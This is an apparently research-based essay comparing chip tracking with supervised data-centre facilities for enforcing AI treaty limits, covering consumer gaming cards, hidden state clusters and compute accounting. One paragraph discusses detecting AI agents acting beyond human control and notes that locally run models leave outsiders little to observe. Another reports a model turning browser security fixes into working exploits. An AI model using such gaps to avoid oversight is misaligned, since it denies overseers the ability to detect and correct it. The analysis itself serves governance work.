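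The developer produced these results itself, probably with the uncompressed model rather than the 4-bit version that fits on a card. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* advises caution about the margins over competitors. It also gives Alibaba's score of 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The best score in Epoch AI's data from the summer of 2025 was 87%, for xAI's Grok 4. Even if Alibaba's figure is a few points too high, a home computer can now answer such questions about as well as the best systems could about a year earlier.

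Older, independent evidence shows a similar lag. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. The average lag was 6 to 7 months on three of its four measures, including GPQA Diamond, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that explanation.

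Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate for gaming cards by late November 2026, but its other data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough for a 32 GB card. The version that Alibaba hosts scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability. Epoch AI's record of leading models shows that the frontier had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, which puts the small model 11 months behind. The margin of error on its score is wide, from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer.

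Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size were about four months behind the frontier. Many of those models need a server full of AI chips. A company or university can run them, but a person with one gaming card is limited to models six to twelve months behind.

Expensive laptops are an intermediate case. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its score on an Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but twice the score on this index doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The latest model also fits only when many of its parameters are compressed to about 2 bits each, which can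 substantially reduce its quality. Even so, the models have clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came from better software.

Alibaba's own models provide another example. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5 on SWE-bench Pro, against 50.9 for the earlier Qwen3.5-397B. The newer model runs in 15 GB, while the older one needs more than 200 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

### Why sales and electricity records don't help

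Shops sell millions of gaming cards, nearly all for games, and the law mostly doesn't restrict them. The main legal definition of an AI chip comes from US export controls. Scher and Thiergart say it is based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the relevant control list entries as 3A090 and 4A090.

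The version that the Commerce Department adopted in October 2023 covers every chip that scores at least 4,800 in total processing performance, a measure on which an H100 scores 15,832. Below 4,800, it covers only the denser chips among those designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards are exempt. Nvidia's fastest card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored just over 4,800, so selling it to China required a licence. But these rules apply to exports, so anyone in an American or European shop can buy the same card without a licence, and no authority records who bought it.

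The electricity bill wouldn't help an investigator either. A powerful gaming card draws about half a kilowatt at full load, less than a kettle or a hair dryer. Four hours of use comes to 2 kilowatt-hours, about 8% of what an average American home uses in a day. A demanding game puts much the same load on the card, so even a perfect meter couldn't distinguish gaming from running a model. The card doesn't need an internet connection to run the model, so a timed location check would often get no reply.

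Internet traffic is better evidence, but mainly for models that run in the cloud. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems acting beyond human control, and interviewed 14 specialists in security and AI. The interviewees had most confidence in watching for traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, but a model on someone's own machine sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders have less to observe as AI agents move from the cloud to local hardware, and say that the chance to detect them "may be closing". Some evidence would remain, such as unexpected connections to other computers or strange behaviour that people report in public, but it usually arrives after the model has acted. None of these methods has yet been tested on a confirmed case.

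### Supervised facilities have the same blind spot

Confining chips to supervised facilities does no better than tracking at controlling home use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require supervision only above the memory of 16 H100s, which equals that of 53 gaming cards with 24 GB each, so a single card falls far below the threshold. The treaty would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, but a hobbyist with one card would need 32 years to reach that.

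Supervision can only help before the developer publishes the model. Inspectors could see a training run, test the result and, if the rules allowed, forbid its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's parameters inside a few well-guarded data centres, which they say may be the only chance to monitor how people use it. They also expect that protecting parameters against the most capable state hackers could take many years. Until then, a model might leak even if its developer never publishes it.

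Nobody can recall a model after it is published. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model is a 15 GB file, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in 20 minutes. The original site could delete its own copy, but not anyone else's. Most of those copies would also be lawful. Alibaba and Meta released Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them.

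A training limit would have to be very low to stop developers from making such models at all. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a study from August 2025 found that developers were training recent open-weight models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as an influential 2022 study had recommended. That study's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the recent practice comes to roughly 400. A 27-billion-parameter model would then see about 11 trillion tokens in training:

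**6 × 27 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP**

The true figure for any model could easily be several times higher or lower. But the estimate is just above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 and far below the limits of 10^25 and 10^27 in other proposals. Even if a government enforced either of those higher limits perfectly, developers could still publish new models for gaming cards every few months.

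A high limit might indirectly slow the improvement of these models. Epoch AI names distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, as one reason that small models improve so quickly. If nobody could train larger models, the small ones would eventually have less to learn from. The size of this effect is unknown, and the limit wouldn't affect models already downloaded.

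### What a fixed limit covers after three years

The training compute needed for a given capability may be falling faster than threefold a year, the rate on which the draft treaty's low limit is based. Epoch AI has estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. It compared frontier models' scores with their training compute and worked out how much of the improvement came from better software.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much higher figure for developers who are matching what others have already done. One commenter objects that training compute is no longer a good measure of the cost, because reasoning models do much more of their work when they run, so some of the apparent saving in training may return as a higher running cost. The objection is a good one, but the commenter agrees that the tasks today's models can do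 cost very little to run. If those tasks were catastrophically dangerous, the running cost wouldn't stop anyone.

The differences between these estimates matter enormously after a few years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall after three years | Run needed today to match a 10^24 run in three years | One card's time to match today's 10^24 run in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 years |
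| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 18 months |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 13 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It would mean that anyone with a gaming card could reproduce today's 10^24 model overnight. A 60-fold gain in one year gives little reason to expect the same gain three years in a row. The last column also leaves out memory limits, which would stop one card from training most large models, and future gains in the speed of gaming cards, which would shorten training.

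Even the threefold and sixfold estimates are troubling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer who stayed within a limit of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-5 in the middle of 2029, a little under four years after its release. If it falls sixfold, the developer could do so at the end of 2027. To still cover the same capability after three years, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster one, which is below the size at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training.

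Running models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The fall reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition as well as better methods, but the reason makes no difference to someone who wants to use a model.

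Koopmanschap and Barten expect some treaty violations to become possible on gaming cards as requirements fall, but they leave these cards out of their analysis. Their confidence in supervised facilities depends partly on that choice, because older and general-purpose chips lack the built-in security that some monitoring methods need. Excluding gaming cards is a reasonable way to keep the paper manageable, but it means that the most careful comparison of enforcement methods so far does not cover the hardware most people own.

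### Do the largest owners of compute stay ahead?

Scher and Thiergart summarise an argument by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown that falling compute requirements help everyone, including those with the most chips. If a new method makes training six times as efficient, a hobbyist and a company with 100,000 AI chips can each do what used to take six times its compute. As long as both can use the method, the company should still have the better model and be the first to reach any new capability, including dangerous ones.

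Regulators who watch only the largest owners would then see each new danger before it reached the public. Past lags between frontier models and comparable models that run on gaming cards suggest a warning of roughly six to twelve months. Governments could use that time to test what frontier models make possible and prepare defences, perhaps using the same models.

Whether six to twelve months of warning is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a security flaw in weeks, but even then there is little time to spare. Epoch AI showed this in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model about 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Firefox's developers had published some security fixes that users had not yet received, and GLM-5.3 turned these into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Defences against a biological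 weapon, such as new vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, could take years, so a warning of less than a year would help much less.

The argument also concerns who has the most capable models, and a criminal may not need those. If a certain level of skill is enough to do serious damage, it matters when models on home computers reach that level, however much better frontier models are by then. Better-equipped defenders can offset some of the danger, but only where defence is possible at a reasonable cost. Scher and Thiergart say only that watching large owners may be enough if the policy is concerned with the highest capabilities at a given time.

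A more durable reason to track large amounts of compute is that running many copies of a model still takes many chips. Based on Epoch AI's memory figures, a 24 GB card running a 27-billion-parameter model has room for one conversation of 8,000 tokens, and a 32 GB card has room for two. Running 10,000 copies at once, to commit fraud or search for security flaws, would take about 5,000 of the larger cards. These would cost $12.5 million at $2,500 each and draw about 2.5 megawatts. Sellers would notice an order of that size, and the power company would notice the electricity use if the cards were in one building.

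This limits what an individual can do at home, but some harms need only one copy of a model, such as sustained help with a single weapon. A criminal could also run the copies on other people's computers. Hackers already hijack strangers' machines to mine cryptocurrency, which spreads the hardware purchases and electricity use over thousands of households.

### Should governments track gaming cards?

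Few people have proposed tracking consumer hardware. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would put export controls on chips that don't count as AI chips. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring might have to include consumer hardware if small models became capable of causing a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that this could infringe on privacy.

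The mildest version would cover only bulk purchases. Sellers could report any customer who bought more than about 50 cards, which together have nearly as much memory as the draft treaty allows outside supervision. They would end up reporting some computer builders, film studios and gaming cafés, but hardly any private individuals. The rule could expose someone assembling a cluster of gaming cards, unless that person split the order between shops, but it would do nothing about a person with one card.

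A registry of every gaming card would be much more intrusive than the one proposed for AI chips, and it would provide very little information. The authority would hold the names and addresses of millions of people who play games. It would also have to follow second-hand sales between individuals, which would be even harder than following sales between companies. An entry would show only that someone owned a gaming card, and nearly every owner has an innocent reason to. The registry would have to include laptops too, because a model like K2 Horizon 7B doesn't need a gaming card.

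To learn more, the authority would need software on each computer that reported what the owner was running, which would be surveillance inside the home. It would also produce mostly false alarms, as screening electricity records would. If 1,000 of 10 million card owners were using a model to do harm, software with the same invented error rates would flag 900 of them and about 100,000 innocent people. Real software could make more errors, because running a model is legal and common, and the software would have to detect what the model was being used for.

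Scher and Thiergart argue that the risks from dangerous AI will usually outweigh the downsides of monitoring. That may be true for data centres, where a few inspectors can learn a great deal, but it is much less convincing for home computers. Monitoring those would invade privacy far more, and anyone with something to hide could disconnect the machine or remove the software. Building the monitoring into the chip would make it harder to remove, but only on new cards. The cards already in people's homes would keep running today's models for as long as they worked.

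## Which catches more, tracking or supervised facilities?

Supervised facilities would catch more than tracking among larger groups of chips, and the choice depends on those because neither regime can do much about a model on a home computer. Inspectors in a facility can find out what its chips are doing and have the power cut, whereas a registry only shows who owns the chips and where they should be. But inspectors can supervise only the chips they know about, and a government that hides 20,000 chips well has a fair chance of escaping both regimes.

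### The argument for tracking chips instead of data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments checking on one another should track AI chips instead of looking for secret data centres. They object to rules that start from buildings, such as a duty to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts, but not to supervised facilities. Their simplest scheme would send inspectors into data centres to count the AI chips and install cameras, so that no chip could leave unnoticed.

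They argue first that the sites worth worrying about may be too small to find. A government could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each, and they think it could easily afford to, even if the split added 30% to the cost. Each site would draw 5 to 6.5 megawatts. The newest chips need liquid cooling, which might reveal a site, but some H100s need only air, and a government could disguise the equipment.

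Evidence since they wrote in 2024 mostly supports them. Distributed training has improved, and open searches still miss a lot. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many data centres below 100 megawatts could escape its searches and together hold significant AI computing power. A hundred megawatts can run 77,000 to 100,000 H100s and is ten times the size at which satellite images seem to become reliable. That 10-megawatt figure is for a program recognising a data centre in a picture of it, whereas Epoch's researchers first have to work out where to look.

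Small sites are as much a problem for supervised facilities as for tracking, because inspectors can't visit a place they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart say a government could probably hide each group of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Twenty such groups would cost about $3.1 billion, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that spreading a run over small sites takes more hardware. An investigator might therefore trace the purchases more easily than the buildings, but this helps tracking only if the records cover the chips.

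Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than buildings to what governments want to control. Most data centres hold few or no AI chips, and inspectors who got into one would look for AI chips anyway. That is right, but the same reasoning supports watching what the chips do, not just tracking them, because most of the proposed limits are on training and chips are only one of the things training needs. At present, watching what chips do means putting inspectors or instruments beside them.

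Their remaining argument is that fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, so governments can follow chips from the start. This works for new chips, which Barnett judges considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggling supports his view, because Nvidia's chips come from very few factories and still disappear several owners later. Huawei's output also never appears in American companies' records.

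Scher and Thiergart want governments to monitor both data-centre construction and chips. They think watching data centres may be enough when nobody is trying very hard to hide, as under an ordinary domestic law. Chips are better to monitor when the suspected cheat is another government.

### Which part of enforcement fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a cluster can get before each part of an agreement stops working. They divide enforcement into stopping people from acquiring untracked chips, finding hidden chips, and preventing misuse of chips the authority knows about. Tracking is the main tool for controlling new chips, and their plan for preventing misuse relies on supervised facilities.

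They expect control of new chips to keep working even if dangerous training someday needs far less compute, because so few factories make AI chips. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. That could change if simpler chips became good enough, but a secret factory would still be easier to find than the small clusters inspectors would be looking for by then.

Preventing misuse also costs more as clusters shrink, but it remains possible because inspectors can still have a chip switched off if they can't tell what it is doing.

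Finding hidden chips is the first step to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but detection gets much worse below that size. If someone is hiding a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

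A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three years, and one of 100,000 could do so in four months. A government that hid its chips well could therefore break even the highest proposed training limits. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no method for finding hidden chips.

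Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the largest possible hidden cluster has roughly a million chips, because they expect that many to remain without a known owner. A hidden cluster could be larger, however, because a government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company.

The search for hidden chips would eventually end, though. If governments controlled all new chips, they would only have to find those hidden before the agreement began. A hidden cluster would slowly shrink as its chips broke, because its owner could not lawfully replace them.

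Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge large gaps in their analysis. They consider only what is technically possible, and legal or commercial obstacles might stop enforcement sooner. They assume that each government enforces the rules at home, without working out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also don't consider what happens after someone detects a violation. The 10,000 figure rests on a single test of satellite images, and the study excludes consumer cards. The order in which the parts fail seems more trustworthy than the exact sizes, because a smaller site leaves less of every kind of evidence.

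### Which methods still work on small clusters?

Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. For their draft treaty, they rated eleven methods of locating chips at six cluster sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one, with separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for other countries checking that search. The table shows seven of the methods.

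| Method | Search by the country's own government | Check by other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 up | Very useful from 10,000 up |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful from 10,000 up, somewhat at 1,000 | Same |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful from 1,000 up, somewhat at 100 and 16 | Very useful from 16 up |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat at 16 | Same |
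| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful from 100 up, somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful from 16 up |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful from 16 up | Very useful from 16 up |

Supply-chain records are still very useful for some groups of chips that are too small for electricity monitoring to help. None of the eleven methods gets any rating for a single chip.

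These are untested judgements by people who favour a treaty, and some look generous. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records more highly for foreign inspectors than for the country's own police, although they expect foreigners to see only samples of the sales data. They may mean that a sample is a good check on whether a government has been honest, which is easier than finding every cluster. Inspections also look more effective in the table than they would be alone, because inspectors need to be told where to look.

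The low rating for electricity seems fair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study has measured how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training. Scher and colleagues rate electricity more highly for international checks, partly because governments would share power data more readily than other intelligence, though a government hiding a cluster could falsify that data.

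### Four cases

Comparing the same event under both regimes shows their differences most clearly. The table gives the scale of four examples, using the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000 and the same optimistic training speed as before.

| Case | Hardware cost | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company openly buying 100,000 chips | $3.1 billion | 100–130 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |
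| Front company acquiring 2,000 | $62 million | 2–2.6 MW | 6 days | 19 months |
| State hiding 20,000 | $620 million | 20–26 MW | 14 hours | 2 months |
| Person with one gaming card | About $2,500 | 0.5 kW | 317 years | 32,000 years |

Any authority would notice a company that openly buys 100,000 chips. Under tracking, it would hear from the power company months before the first chip ran, and then from the seller. Once the chips arrived, it would know their owner, number and address, but not when the company started a forbidden training run. It could demand records, fine the company or go to court, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would be over in three hours and one of 10^26 in less than two weeks, so the authority would probably be punishing a violation that had already happened.

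Inspectors in a supervised facility could refuse permission for a training run in advance, or cut the power if the company trained a model anyway. They would have to act quickly, because a daily check of the logs would come too late to stop a three-hour run. Slow cables between the chips would help more than a daily check, because they would prevent the company from training that fast. The difference between tracking and supervised facilities matters less for an honest company, since a legal duty to report large training runs might be enough.

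Supervised facilities have the clearest advantage against the front company. Under tracking, its purchase of 2,000 chips looks lawful, and the record stays accurate until the chips move. If the chips are supposed to respond to location checks, the authority might notice within days that they have stopped responding, but otherwise it could take months or years to discover the move. Random checks of the whole registry would rarely find a gap this small. By the time somebody visits, the authority may only be able to prosecute the directors and stop further sales.

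If the law allowed large deliveries only to supervised facilities, the company would need a place in one before it could receive the chips. An order for any other address would be illegal, and officials could block it before shipment. If the chips vanished on the way, inspectors would know on the day the chips were due, and would know who had last signed for them. The company could still bribe somebody or send dummy servers, but the dummies would have to fool people who switched them on.

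Tracking could provide much of this advantage. Before releasing a large order, officials could require the buyer to show them a data centre with enough power and cooling for the chips. This would stop companies that exist only on paper from receiving large orders, though it would not keep the chips at the data centre.

Neither regime is good at catching a state that hides 20,000 chips. If the state hid them before the agreement began, they would not be in any register or supervised facility. They are about 0.1% of the world total, too few to leave a noticeable gap in the accounts. The government could also split them among four sites of 5,000, supply its own electricity and give false records to foreigners. A spy or whistleblower might reveal the chips after several years, or never, but the whole cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

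Other governments would then have much the same options under either regime. They could ask for an inspection, which the host might refuse, and then turn to sanctions or, under the draft treaty, to force as a last resort. Supervision makes some kinds of cheating harder, because a government would struggle to remove 20,000 chips from buildings with foreign inspectors inside and would have to hide them in advance. Barnett warns that governments might do this if they expect restrictions, so a long public negotiation could make the problem worse.

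Neither tracking nor supervised facilities would detect someone running a downloaded model at home, so the authority could act only after that person had caused harm. The only advantage of supervised facilities here is that they offer a chance to stop the model from being trained. Even when a developer hasn't published a dangerous model, Barnett doubts that a government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

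### Speed, cost and intrusion

An authority could introduce tracking sooner than it could confine all chips to supervised facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a chip registry as needing engineering work but no basic research, and cloud companies' billing records as usable today. However, Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the largest data centres in days or weeks, so inspectors could start work there before a registry was finished. Moving smaller clusters into supervised facilities would take longer.

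Delay is also risky. Barnett warns that the wide spread of AI chips among small owners might be effectively irreversible. A registry can't prevent that spread, but a government that later wanted to bring the chips together would have a list of their owners. This seems a good reason to begin tracking, even for people who think tracking isn't enough.

Tracking is also cheaper. Remote location checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year by published estimates, and Shavit's sampling scheme would need a few hundred inspectors. Supervised facilities need inspectors on site all the time. Suppose 1,000 facilities each had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty day and night. Covering each post takes about five people, so this would require 10,000 inspectors, costing $2 billion a year at $200,000 each. The numbers in this example are invented, but they suggest that an industry with hundreds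 of billions of dollars' worth of chips could afford the staffing.

Keeping chips idle could cost much more than paying inspectors. If a tenth of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents had to stay off because nobody could verify their use, and a chip normally lasts five years, owners would lose about $12.5 billion worth of hardware a year, plus the income the chips could have produced. Better monitoring tools would save money as well as improve enforcement.

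Intrusion is harder to compare, because the regimes affect different people. A registry collects a little information about every owner, most of it already in commercial invoices. Searches of electricity records affect many people who own no AI chips. Supervision affects fewer organisations but reveals far more about each, including code, training data and perhaps the model itself. Baker and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could expose sensitive information and hold back innovation. They would monitor only people who use thousands of AI chips for several months. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would cover many more companies and universities.

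Supervision might replace export restrictions in some places. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users along with military ones. If inspectors could check how buyers used the chips, the government might allow more sales, and buyers there could reasonably prefer inspection to getting no chips.

### Seeing what the chips do, and stopping them

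Baker and colleagues distinguish the work a data centre declares from the work it doesn't. Inspectors have to check that the declared work is what the operator claims, and that the chips had no time left for anything forbidden. Tracking can help find undeclared data centres, but it reveals very little about undeclared work in a known one. Cloud companies' billing records help a little, but a company running its own chips has no such outside record.

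Even in a supervised facility, showing that no forbidden training took place can be difficult. Scher and Thiergart call the method "compute accounting". The operator lists what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the list as they can, and then everyone works out whether the unverified time was enough for a violation. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents can do this much work:

**100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP**

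A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.4% of the chips' working time, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of that time to rule one out. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would need to account for only about 61%. A low limit is therefore hard to enforce even when inspectors can see every chip, unless the operator runs one long job that is easy to check or slow cables make training impractical.

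The main practical advantage of supervision is that inspectors can stop a forbidden run as soon as they find it. Under tracking, a cloud company can suspend a customer's account in minutes, but stopping a run in an owner's own building requires the owner's cooperation or the police. That may be fast enough in a country with working courts if the run lasts for months.

Engineers could give tracking a similar power by building off-switches into chips. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, a chip would fall to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Nobody has such a system ready, so for now shutting chips down requires someone who can reach the power supply. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that can measure and limit their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. According to the paper,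 few governments are likely to accept chips that a foreign authority could disable.

### Why each regime needs the other

Governments would have to find the chips before moving them, so the draft treaty effectively begins with a registry. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect this to expose even some secret government projects, because most of the chips in those projects probably passed through an ordinary seller. Registering only new chips and letting the old ones wear out would not be enough, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

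Records depend just as much on inspection. An entry that puts 5,000 chips in a building in Johor is unverified until somebody physically checks the chips, as Nvidia found with Megaspeed. Remote checks help, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can refuse to install the software. Without visits, a registry is least accurate for people who have a reason to lie.

Supervised facilities would make inspections easier to organise. The draft treaty forbids governments from spreading chips across more sites than inspectors can cover, and suggests that every site be within 12 hours of an international airport. Chips would move less often, and each move would have a known destination where someone would count them. Inspectors could then spend less time working out which of thousands of small owners to visit, and more time looking for chips that never arrived.
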